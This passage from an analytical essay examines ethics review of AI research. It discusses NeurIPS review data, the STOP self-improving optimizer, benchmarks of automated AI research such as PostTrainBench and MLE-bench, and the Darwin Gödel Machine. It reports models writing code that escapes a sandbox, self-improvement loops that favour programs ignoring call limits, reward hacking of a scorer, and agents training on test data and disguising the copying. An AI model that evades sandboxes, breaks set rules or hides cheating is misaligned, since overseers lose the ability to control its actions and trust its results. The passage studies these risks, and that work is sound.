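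Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. Based on percentages from Bengio and colleagues, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39% of papers with two ethics reviews, neither saw one in about 35%, and they split on the remaining 26%. Prunkl and colleagues had noted similar inconsistency among institutional review boards, which have decades of practice and answer a narrower question.

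Most of the recurring problems involved data about people, biased models, surveillance or fake content. The organisers also found that some authors had attacked publicly deployed systems without adequately warning those responsible before publication. To catch papers reviewers had missed, the 2021 chairs searched submissions for the names of retracted datasets and for topics such as face generation and surveillance. A paper on an agent that rewrites its own code could easily contain none of these terms.

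The problems with flagging continued in 2022. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, report 419 flagged papers in the main track. For 115 of these, the reviewer selected no category of concern. The organisers checked those 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. The separate datasets track had 81 flagged papers, 31 of them with confirmed issues. The ethics chairs considered four of those severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

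NeurIPS (2023) reported 502 flagged papers, 3.77% of that year's submissions. NAACL (2021) reports that reviewers for NAACL, a language processing conference, sent 8% of main-track papers to ethics review in 2021 after considering a set of ethics questions for each paper. The difference suggests that reviewers' instructions may affect the flagging rate as much as the research does, although the two conferences also publish different kinds of work.

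The number of submissions makes careful review harder. NeurIPS received 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If reviewers flagged papers at the 2023 rate, about 810 would need ethics review. With two ethics reviewers per paper and five papers per reviewer, the conference would need about 325 volunteers. In 2022 it invited 328 people to be ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed.

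### Whether authors changed what they did

Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers asked authors to add material in two-thirds of the reviews and to remove something in only six. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem about twice as often as they asked them to reduce it. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were open to at least some of the suggestions in every reply. One team agreed to replace a retracted dataset, explaining that it had used the data only because an earlier paper had.

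Authors who agreed to make changes may not have made them. The conference checked the changes only for conditionally accepted papers, and Liu and colleagues did not report comparing the submitted and final versions of the rest. Their sample also favours cooperative authors, because it includes every accepted paper that went through ethics review but leaves out 215 rejected papers whose reviews stayed private. Bengio and colleagues found that authors responded to only 31% of ethics reviews across all flagged papers.

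A similar study would be harder today, because authors of accepted papers can keep their ethics reviews private, as Chen and Hyland (2025) explain.

Even a full set of reviews would miss the most important effect the requirement could have, that a researcher might drop a dangerous project or choose a safer one. Abandoned projects don't produce papers that can be counted. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and tracking the content of statements over several years, but NeurIPS ended the compulsory statements after one year. A stronger test would be to randomly assign the requirement to some research groups and compare their later projects with those of the other groups.

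Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines AI projects before they are funded, which is early enough to change them. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Stanford, Microsoft and DeepMind started their own reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus, so the NeurIPS requirement may have had its largest effect outside the conference. An evaluator can check whether a review before funding changed a project's plan by comparing the proposal before and after the reviewers' comments. To find out whether the research became safer, the evaluator would also have to follow the project to its end and compare it with similar projects that had no review.

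Asking researchers about risks early does not guarantee useful answers. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British pilot in which nanoscience researchers applying for grants had to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, the applicants said they felt "out of their depth". Applicants who considered larger effects in more detail had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

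## The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023)

By 2023 NeurIPS no longer required authors to write a statement about possible harms, but a paper at one of that year's workshops included an unusually direct one. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch et al., 2023) described a short program that used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to rewrite itself. The paper had a section titled "Concerns about Developing STOP" and mentioned these concerns in the abstract, next to the technical results. Though only three paragraphs long, the section is the clearest early attempt to explain why anyone should build a self-improving system despite the danger, and the first to make full use of the early-observation argument.

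### How the loop works

STOP starts with the seed improver, a short Python program for improving other programs. It gives a language model a program and a description of how that program will be scored, prompts the model for better versions, scores them and returns the best one.

The team mainly used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each puzzle has a hidden selection of positions in a string of ten 0s and 1s. The solving program sees 100 such strings, each labeled by whether the selected positions hold an odd or even number of 1s, but some labels are wrong. It then has two seconds to predict the labels of 20 new strings. Its score is the share it gets right, so guessing scores about 50%.

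The improver is itself a program, so it can also take its own code as input. For that it needs a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues run an improver $I$ on a set $D$ of tasks and average the scores of the programs it returns, which they call its meta-utility:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the starting program for a task, $u$ is the task's scoring function and $L$ is the language model. Each version of the improver then produces the next one:

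$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

The current improver prompts GPT-4 for better improvers, tests each candidate by having it improve parity-solving programs, and returns the best one, which runs the next round. A round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4. The method assumes that an improver good at improving parity solvers will also be good at improving improvers, and the paper acknowledges that this measure is indirect.

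### What the improved versions could do

GPT-4 proposed a range of known search methods. The most common was beam search, which keeps the few best attempts so far and develops each further. GPT-4 also proposed many genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate earlier solutions. Many of these were unlikely to work because they changed random characters in the code. After ten rounds, one improver that STOP had selected kept a list of its best solutions and alternated between requesting less varied and more varied replies from GPT-4.

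The team tested whether an improver that STOP had optimised on the parity puzzle would also do better on new tasks. One was 3SAT, where a program must set variables to true or false to satisfy every one of a set of three-part conditions. The test formulas had 50 variables and 200 conditions, and a program had 10 milliseconds to solve each. The programs produced with the seed improver solved 21.2% of the formulas, compared with 75.1% for those produced with the improved version.

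The loop worked much worse with weaker models. With GPT-3.5, performance fell over successive rounds, and only 12% of runs improved by at least 3%. Mixtral, a model with public weights, also got worse, though more gradually. Because STOP relies on a test score rather than proof, it can adopt a bad change that then damages later versions.

Zelikman and colleagues do prove a result about transfer. Suppose that the tasks are $n$ independent draws from some larger population, and that improvers are at most $l$ characters long in an alphabet $\Sigma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no such improver's average score on the $n$ tasks differs from its expected score on new ones by as much as

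$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(l\ln|\Sigma| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

This guarantee is too loose to be much use in practice. For programs of up to 2,000 characters in a 100-character alphabet, reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.1 with 95% confidence would take more than 900,000 tasks. The case for transfer therefore depends on experiments like the one with 3SAT. The theorem also covers only scores, and an improver could score well on new tasks while ignoring the limits people had set.

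### "Not full" self-improvement

The concerns section opens with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who predicted in 1966 that programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement would set off "a rapid evolutionary process". Zelikman and colleagues conclude that researchers should weigh the risks and benefits carefully, and call their contribution a "small advance".

The paper's first reason for reassurance is that STOP does not alter the language model, so it is not full recursive self-improvement. The model's weights do stay fixed, but under the definition that Pu and colleagues later proposed, STOP still has the structure of recursive self-improvement, because the program it revises then makes the next revision.

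The fixed weights provide some safety, because GPT-4 knows no more after ten rounds than it did before the first. However, the 3SAT result shows that a better scaffold can make the same model perform far better, and the paper concludes that a language model can optimise itself without changes to its weights. The forum post *risks from gpt 4 byproduct of recursively optimizing ais* warns that the programs people were building around GPT-4 could keep getting better at pursuing a goal while GPT-4 itself stayed the same, with little oversight of each change. One of its examples was a program that had failed, so the danger it describes was theoretical rather than observed.

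The dependence on GPT-4 also weakens the reassurance. If the loop fails with GPT-3.5 but works with GPT-4, the same loop may work even better with a later model. Zelikman and colleagues concede that it is difficult to assess how general their approach is, especially with increasingly powerful models.

### No better than experts

The Self-Taught Optimizer paper next doubts that STOP's scaffolds are superior to those that experts build by hand and argues that, if they are not, STOP is "not (currently) enabling additional AI misuse". The concerns section cites no comparison to support this doubt, although it was plausible in 2023 because many of the proposed genetic algorithms made no sense. On the other hand, the paper notes that GPT-4's beam searches resembled Tree of Thoughts, a method that researchers published in 2023, after the model's training data ended in September 2021. This suggests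 that some proposals were close to what experts were inventing at the time.

Even if the belief was correct, the conclusion doesn't follow. An automatic system that only matches an expert can still help a non-expert who could not hire one, a person in what Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone". STOP probably gave such people little extra help, since many hand-made scaffolds were already public and thousands of GPT-4 calls per round cost money. The paper could have argued this, but its ethics statement considers only whether STOP beats the experts.

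### Sandbox avoidance and reward hacking

The statement's main claimed benefit is that STOP lets people study how self-improving code goes wrong. The paper supports this with its own experiment. The researchers added a sandbox setting to the seed improver, had each of two models write 10,000 independent improvements, and counted how many contained code that would have run outside the sandbox. They repeated the test with a warning not to change the setting. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

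| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% (0.31–0.57%) | 0.46% (0.35–0.61%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% (0.07–0.21%) | 0.17% (0.11–0.27%) |

The warning made no statistically significant difference for either model. The researchers also found nothing that looked malicious in the plans the models wrote alongside the code. When a plan discussed removing the sandbox, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar.

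Even a rate of 0.42% matters because a self-improving system generates many candidates. In the sandbox version of STOP, an improver could score up to 25 candidate improvers in a round. If it used all 25 and the rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one unsandboxed candidate would be $1-(1-0.0042)^{25}$, or about 10%, per round and about 65% over ten rounds. STOP would have to run that candidate to score it, so the code might do damage even if STOP did not adopt it.

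GPT-4 tampered with the setting at 3.5 times the rate of GPT-3.5. This is a reason to worry about stronger models, though a comparison of two models can't establish a trend. GPT-4 may simply have written more elaborate programs, which gave it more opportunities to tamper.

The paper also makes a less formal but arguably more troubling observation about the limits the team set on how many times a program could call the model and the scoring function. When the team did not strictly enforce these limits, most of the generated programs kept to them at first. But the programs that ignored the limits performed better, so the improver picked them. Revised versions often left out the limits, supposedly for simplicity. So even if a model rarely proposes breaking a rule, the loop can make rule-breaking common whenever it raises the score. The sandbox rates do not capture this effect, because the researchers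 measured them on single proposals and never ran the code.

The paper's example of reward hacking comes from an early version of the parity task, in which one improvement returned its predictions in an unexpected format and the scoring code reported an accuracy of more than 1000%. The code probably compared every prediction with every answer. With 20 of each, there are 400 pairs, of which about half match by chance, and dividing 200 matches by 20 questions gives 10, or 1000%. This error was obvious because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but one that raised the score from 61% to 75% would have looked like progress, and the loop would have built on it.

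### Seeing problems early

Zelikman and colleagues end the statement by arguing for early observation. They "would rather first observe problems with GPT-4 in simplified settings" than in real use of more powerful models. They add that understanding how language models improve their scaffolds could help people reduce the harm from better models.

This preference is reasonable if someone is going to build the more powerful systems anyway. The statement's argument depends on that assumption without stating it, which makes it similar to the replaceability argument. If work like STOP leads to stronger systems sooner, the study helps create the problem that it lets researchers observe early.

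The argument also requires faults in weak systems to resemble those in strong ones. STOP offers some support for this, since both models sometimes wrote code that would have left the sandbox. The statement's claim that the simplistic ways in which current models disable the sandbox "are easily detectable" has weaker support. The researchers found them with a simple search for telltale text, which can only find obvious cases and so gives little indication of how many subtle ones there were. The search could also have counted some harmless programs, because code that appears in a program may never run.

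The team also claims in the statement that scaffolds are easier to interpret than changes to a language model, citing a 2023 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. They rely on this claim again in an impact statement in a later version of the paper, where they say that self-improving code generation produces interpretable code, which makes unintended behaviour easier for people to detect. Their experience partly supports this, because they could read GPT-4's stated reasons for removing the sandbox. But they used an automatic search to find the suspicious programs among thousands, and a stated reason such as efficiency may not be why the model wrote the code.

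Early observation reduces risk only if somebody also turns the observations into remedies. The paper tested one remedy for sandbox avoidance, the warning, and found no benefit. It left techniques against reward hacking to future work. The negative result on the warning is still useful because it gives developers a reason not to rely on a written instruction where they could enforce a limit in the surrounding system.

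Only part of the benefit depended on building the optimizer. The sandbox-bypass rates came from single requests to improve the seed program, so the team could have published them without showing that the full loop works or releasing its code. The finding about call limits did require the loop, because it took repeated selection to show that rule-breaking programs would win.

### What the statement did well and what it left out

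Most of the 2021 NeurIPS statements that Liu and colleagues read only named a harm, but Zelikman and colleagues also measured one. They write that they added the sandbox to explore potential risks, so in this case concern about harm appears to have led to an experiment as well as a written discussion.

"Self-Taught Optimizer" also makes its reassurance conditional. It uses the qualifiers "at this point" and "currently", compares STOP with what experts could do, and says the assessment would change if somebody added fine-tuning of the model to the loop. Readers can check years later whether those conditions still hold, which they couldn't do if the paper had said only that the benefits outweigh the risks.

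The largest omission is an estimate of how much the paper would help other people build such systems. It included the seed improver, the scoring functions and examples of the strategies that GPT-4 proposed, and the team published the code in a Microsoft repository. This material is as useful for building a stronger optimizer as it is for reproducing the safety findings. Neither the concerns section nor the impact statement discusses withholding anything, or whether safety researchers or developers of more capable agents would benefit more from the work. The closest they come to addressing these questions is to call the advance small.

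The impact statement is also vague about benefits. It mentions education, health and quality of life, which are possible benefits of AI in general, but does not connect them to STOP. It says that the research "in balance, contributes to the study of a problem that is net beneficial". The only specific benefits it names are readable code and the chance to study unintended behaviour quantitatively.

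### Which conditions have lapsed

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared in 2025, produced coding agents that performed about as well as ones designed by people. Nobody can now rule out that such systems have increased misuse on the ground that automatically built scaffolds are worse than experts' work, though this result does not prove that they have.

Fixed weights also no longer offer general reassurance about self-improving systems. When the paper came out, OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its interface, and the statement cites this as the reason someone might add fine-tuning to the loop. Ren and colleagues' 2026 survey treats weight changes as one of the two standard ways for an agent to improve itself. STOP itself and later systems that change only their scaffolds still leave the weights fixed.

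The statement's argument for seeing problems with GPT-4 first also applied only for a while, because developers now build self-improving agents on much stronger models. The simple faults of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to what a search for sandbox avoidance would need to find today. For example, a search for code that leaves the sandbox would have missed the instruction to skip certificate checks in the Hyperagents experiment.

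STOP's dependence on a closed model was a further safeguard, which the concerns section does not mention. OpenAI could cut off a user who ran the loop for harmful purposes. Zelikman and colleagues thought the method unlikely to work consistently with any open model of the time, and they listed the dependence as a limitation because OpenAI might withdraw the model and leave others unable to reproduce the results. The safeguard is gone too, now that anyone can download models more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023.

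## Benchmarks that measure whether AI can do AI research

Zelikman and colleagues built a self-improving program and then looked for its faults. Researchers who write benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring) can claim to add less to the danger, because they only measure how well existing agents do AI research. They justify this work by arguing that developers and governments need a test to detect whether agents have become able to speed up AI research, so that they have warning before the effects arrive.

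These benchmarks are meant to measure how capable systems are, even if nothing goes wrong, whereas the early-observation argument is about finding faults in weak systems. A benchmark only works as a warning if the score reflects the danger and somebody acts on it in time.

### MLE-bench

OpenAI published the first of these benchmarks, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), in October 2024. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. One competition involved deciphering ancient scrolls, and another involved predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade. An agent gets 24 hours and one graphics processor to train a model and submit predictions. A program scores the predictions and compares the score with those of the people who originally entered. The main measure is the share of attempts that would have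 won at least a bronze medal, which in a competition with 1,000 or more teams means finishing in the top 10%.

The best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview model running in AIDE, a scaffold Weco AI had built for this kind of work, won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions. With eight attempts at each competition, it won a medal at least once in 34.1% of them. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that reached medal level in up to 47% of the competitions with more advanced scaffolds.

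Chan and colleagues begin their ethics statement with the benefits of automated research, including faster progress in healthcare, climate science and AI safety. They also warn that agents able to rewrite their own training code might improve the strongest models much faster than people can. They say people might then develop models capable of catastrophic harm or misuse before anyone knew how to secure and control them.

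The team released the benchmark's code, partly to "increase transparency into acceleration risks at research labs". The team left out only the code for running agents at scale, because it was specific to OpenAI's computers. The risks in the statement therefore don't seem to have restricted the release.

The statement comes close to setting a warning threshold. Chan and colleagues believe that a model able to solve "a large fraction of MLE-bench" could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. But they give no number, so it is unclear whether 47% counts as a large fraction. Their limitations section also gives a reason to discount a high score. Kaggle supplies a clear problem, clean data and a measure of success, whereas researchers often have to work these out themselves.

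### PaperBench and RepliBench

OpenAI's next benchmark was closer to real research. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 papers from ICML 2024 and asked them to reproduce the experiments from scratch, without seeing the authors' code. The evaluators then ran each agent's code on a fresh machine to distinguish real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

For each paper, one of its authors helped write a grading scheme that breaks the work into smaller and smaller requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. A submission passes or fails each of the smallest requirements, and its score is a weighted average. Expert graders needed tens of hours per attempt, so a language model does the grading. Starace and colleagues compared its grades with those of human experts and found that it was right about 83% of the time.

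The best agent in the main experiment, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, but its score rose to 24.4% when the team changed the prompts and prevented it from quitting early. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people who had or were studying for a machine learning doctorate scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. These results are for models from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

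In the impact statement, Starace and colleagues suggest that AI-driven research could speed up work on safety and alignment, but they also worry that models able to refine the latest techniques might lead to new systems with "minimal time for thorough risk assessment". The statement doesn't discuss deliberate misuse. The team released the benchmark and a cheaper version that grades only the code. It kept a further set of papers for OpenAI's internal use, but did not give safety as the reason.

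RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published the same month, tests whether an agent could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. An agent could do this without improving anything, so a high score would be a warning about losing control of AI systems rather than about faster research. Still, the benchmark shows that at least one government body wanted this general kind of warning enough to write its own test.

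### PostTrainBench

Post-training is the stage at which developers turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Rank and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do it alone. An agent gets one of four small language models and one of seven tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice. It has ten hours, one powerful graphics processor and internet access. It must choose the training data and method and submit the trained model, but it may not train on the test questions or submit somebody else's model.

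The overall score is a weighted average in which the weight of test $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the score of the untrained models and $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ that of the versions their developers trained. An agent that closes the whole gap on any one test therefore gains the same amount, about 6 points, whether the test is easy or hard.

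Scores on *PostTrainBench* have risen quickly. The ICML version of the paper reports a higher best score than the original from March 2026, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a still higher one on version 1.1 of the benchmark. Because the versions differ, the later scores are only roughly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Agent or comparison | Score |
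|---|---|
| Untrained models | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Untrained models shown a few solved examples | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, best agent in March 2026 | 23.2% |
| Best agent in the ICML version | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, version 1.1 | 33.8% |
| Developers' own trained versions | 51.1% |

The early part of this rise is less alarming than it looks. Rank and colleagues expect scores of about 30% to be relatively easy to reach, because untrained models often produce the right answer in the wrong format. Their results support this. Of Opus 4.6's 23.2 points, 5.7 came from function calling, in which a model must write a correctly formatted request to another program. On the other six tests combined, the models Opus 4.6 trained earned 17.5 points, while untrained models that were shown a few solved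 examples earned 18.0.

Scores above 30% are harder to explain by formatting alone, although agents have other shortcuts. Gao and colleagues measured 36.4% in their own runs for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In ten runs, the agent used a larger model to teach the small one. The rules allow this, but it takes relatively little research skill.

An automated judge also flagged 23 cases of cheating on the benchmark by five of the agents Rank and colleagues had added to the evaluation. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one, it copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names, which the team interpreted as an attempt to hide the copying. Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's interface to generate training data, but did so four and a half hours later. By then, the instruction had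 probably dropped out of the text the model could see.

These findings are useful to anyone who plans to let agents run unattended. The team also claims that more capable agents break the rules more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. Opus 4.6 was the best agent and broke the rules most often, but the second-best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no violations, and Kimi K2.5 cheated on four tests while scoring only 10.3%.

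The impact statement is four sentences long and mentions none of this. Rank and colleagues say that autonomous research could accelerate both benefits and risks, and acknowledge that learning which approaches work could help people build more capable agents as well as safer ones. They claim "informed discussion about AI development trajectories" as the benefit, but do not say why it outweighs the help to developers. The paper treats risk more seriously in its discussion section, which calls for robust oversight before agents can automate post-training broadly.

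The workshop version of *PostTrainBench* links to public code and a public leaderboard, and the team has published transcripts of agents' runs. Rank and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that one of their funders, the company Thoughtful, is committed to supporting PostTrainBench as an open benchmark for the post-training research community. That community includes safety researchers, but also many people whose job is to make models more capable.

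### Whether anyone has acted on the scores

Chan et al. and Starace et al. both suggest that developers could use the papers' benchmarks in the same three documents: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents set out which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. But the two papers only propose this use. For a benchmark to serve as a warning, a company would have to adopt it and decide what score should trigger action.

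OpenAI has taken at least the first step with PostTrainBench. Gao and colleagues report that the system card for GPT-5.6 introduced a shorter version, PostTrainBench-Lite, with three small models, four tests and a five-hour limit. For each combination of model and test, the score is

$$r = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{s^{\text{trial}} - s^{\text{base}}}{s^{\text{instruct}} - s^{\text{base}}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

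where $s^{\text{trial}}$ is the result of the model the agent trained, and "clamp" means that anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. An agent scores 0 if its model is no better than the untrained one, and 1 if it matches the developer's version. Cheating also scores 0.

OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The company adapted a benchmark from outside researchers for this official safety report, which is good evidence that such tests can inform a company's assessment, but not that any particular score would have changed the conclusion. Gao and colleagues measured the earlier GPT-5.5 at 53 out of 100 on the Lite version, but outsiders cannot tell from that score alone how close the model was to the threshold.

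Low scores can also give false reassurance, because they depend heavily on the scaffold. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o won medals in 0.8% of competitions with one scaffold and 8.7% with another. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 7.7% in a general-purpose scaffold and 19.7% in OpenAI's own. Starace and colleagues say their results are not an upper limit on what the models can do. A safety team that treats the first published score as a limit may give its warning late.

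One advantage of public benchmarks is that a government institute or university can run them without a company's cooperation. Based on the costs Rank and colleagues give, a full evaluation of Opus 4.6 costs at most about $1,600. Starace and colleagues put the cost of running o1 once on all 20 PaperBench papers at $8,000, plus about $1,300 for grading. These are small sums for a government. But outsiders can normally test a model only after its release, by which time the company could have been using it for months to speed up its own research.

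### A public test is also a target

*Leaderboard Incentives*, an ICML paper, treats benchmarking as a game in which a designer chooses a test and competing developers then decide how much effort to put into raising their scores. Developers can raise a score through improvements specific to the benchmark, without making the model better in general. If they do this with a benchmark for AI research, the score becomes a less reliable warning that AI can do that research.

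Besides the problem of false alarms, a second problem arises if the improvements are real. People who work to raise the score may end up building agents that are better at AI research, which brings closer the danger the benchmark was meant to detect.

Within months, researchers were working to raise scores on PostTrainBench. Gao and colleagues, from ByteDance and universities in Hong Kong and Beijing, turned published papers into 281 practice tasks of the same type. They recorded stronger models attempting the tasks, kept the successful transcripts and trained two smaller models on them. The larger, with 35 billion parameters, went from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench, slightly above GPT-5.5 in the same setup. They released the code and data, and listed five other methods that people had used to raise scores on the benchmark.

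Some of the improvement seems to be genuine skill. Before training, the model completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 combinations of small model and test, and afterwards in all 28. It also made fewer configuration errors, such as one that stops a trained model from ending its answers. But it scored zero on the competition mathematics test in the Lite version. Gao and colleagues also did not use it to train a better version of itself, a stronger form of recursive self-improvement that they describe as a future plan.

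Other researchers have built on MLE-bench in a similar way. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes two projects that created more such tasks, along with its own project, which uses reinforcement learning to make the underlying models better at machine learning engineering.

### What MLE-bench did for AIDE

The history of AIDE shows how the same benchmark can be both a warning and a help to developers. Weco AI announced AIDE, a scaffold, in April 2024, six months before MLE-bench, and claimed that it beat more than half of the human competitors in Kaggle's data science competitions. When Chan and colleagues tested this claim on their own selection of competitions, they found that the models available when AIDE was announced would have beaten the median competitor only about 10% of the time. They concluded that their competitions were harder than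 Weco's, and the lower figure was reassuring for anyone worried about automated research.

Developers who wanted to build better agents could also learn from the same paper which design to copy and why. With GPT-4o as the model, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of competitions, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% for two general-purpose scaffolds using the same model. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution for the full 24 hours, whereas the other two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes.

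Weco returned to MLE-bench in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The team started with a pared-down version of AIDE, let a self-improvement loop rewrite it for eight days, and reported gains on 22 of the MLE-bench competitions. The final version at least matched an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

Srikanth and colleagues used a separate set of tasks, some of them also in machine learning engineering, to choose which changes to keep. They used MLE-bench only to check whether the gains carried over, so the loop did not train on it. AIDE also predates MLE-bench, and Weco could have run the loop without the benchmark. This case therefore only partly supports the objection.

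MLE-bench provided credible evidence that the loop worked. That evidence helps Weco decide whether to continue and gives competitors a reason to try something similar. A government watching for self-improving research agents would want the same evidence. As long as the results are public, companies and governments can both use them.

### Hidden tasks and restricted release

The usual response when a benchmark becomes a target is to keep some tasks secret, as OpenAI did with its extra PaperBench papers. This works fairly well against inflated scores, since an agent that has only memorised the public tasks will do badly on hidden ones. It does not stop people from using the public tasks to build better agents, and hidden tests can even help them do so. For example, the loop that rewrote AIDE selected changes by their scores on data the agent could not see, which made it harder for an agent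 to be selected for exploiting the visible score.

Secrecy also limits who receives the warning. If only OpenAI can run the hidden PaperBench tasks, outsiders cannot verify the results and learn them only when OpenAI publishes them.

Rank and colleagues plan to release harder versions of PostTrainBench as agents improve. Version 1.1, from July 2026, was meant to make the benchmark more resistant to reward hacking. Such updates keep the scores informative but make it harder to compare agents over time. Each harder version also gives developers a new goal, so the updates do not address the risk of acceleration.

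A team could instead restrict the whole benchmark to safety researchers and government evaluators. The easier the benchmark is for others to rebuild, the less this would achieve. PostTrainBench combines public models with existing tests, so a competent team could reconstruct most of it from the paper. The same is largely true of MLE-bench, whose competitions are public. PaperBench would be much harder to copy, since each paper's grading scheme took several weeks and the help of one of that paper's authors. Withholding the material would therefore have made the most difference for PaperBench, but the public would then have had to trust OpenAI's scores.

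A narrower option is to publish the scores but restrict the transcripts. When Gao and colleagues set up their evaluation, they downloaded in advance the datasets that other agents had used in the transcripts on the PostTrainBench website, so those transcripts saved later agents some of the work of finding good data. If the PostTrainBench team had shared the transcripts only with people studying cheating, outsiders would still have seen the scores rise. But fewer people could have checked the judge's findings, and the judge can make mistakes.

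Such restrictions would have little effect on the largest developers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI has an internal benchmark for recursive self-improvement, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5. A public benchmark adds little to what such a company can already measure. The replaceability argument is therefore fairly strong for OpenAI. It is weaker for groups in something like Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", which have the computers to train agents but no good test of their own.

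The conflict would be less severe if the benchmark measured something worth optimising. Rank and colleagues suggest asking agents to insert a hidden flaw into the model they are training, or to evade oversight, and then measuring whether they comply and whether monitors catch them. Training to raise scores on such a test might produce agents that refuse harmful instructions and monitors that catch agents that comply. It might also produce agents that recognise the test and behave well only during it, so evaluators would still need some hidden tasks.

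## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents (2025–2026)

Developers can also put a benchmark inside a self-improving system and use the scores to choose which versions of an agent to build on. In May 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues posted a preprint, *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describing a coding agent that rewrites its own code and stores the resulting versions in an archive. A later version of the paper, prepared for ICLR, includes an ethics statement in which they judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. In March 2026, some of the same researchers presented Hyperagents, a system that can also rewrite its own procedure for making improvements. Both papers give enough detail for readers to compare the safety claims with what happened in the experiments.

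### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues consider the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required impossible in practice, so their system tests each change on programming tasks instead.

The system starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) and a short Python scaffold with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views and overwrites files. Since the agent can edit other programs, it can also edit a copy of its own code.

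In each round, an outer program picks a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, and writes a request for one new feature that should help with coding in general. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The outer program tests the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. It discards the child if the child can no longer edit code, and otherwise adds it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds.

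To choose a parent, the program gives each agent $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks the agent solved and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight. Suppose that one agent solved half of its tasks, another solved a fifth, and neither has children. Their weights are 0.5 and 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two agents have roughly the same chance.

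Weak agents can therefore still have descendants, and this helped in the main experiment, where two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

Most of the changes improved the agents' tools and working methods. One agent could replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best.

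### How much of the gain came from self-improvement

In 2025, with the models of that time, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The best SWE-bench agent did about as well as the leading open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but worse than the best closed-source agents.

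Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot column gives scores on the 50 tasks they used in these runs, not the full benchmark.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, so each agent builds on the latest working one | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
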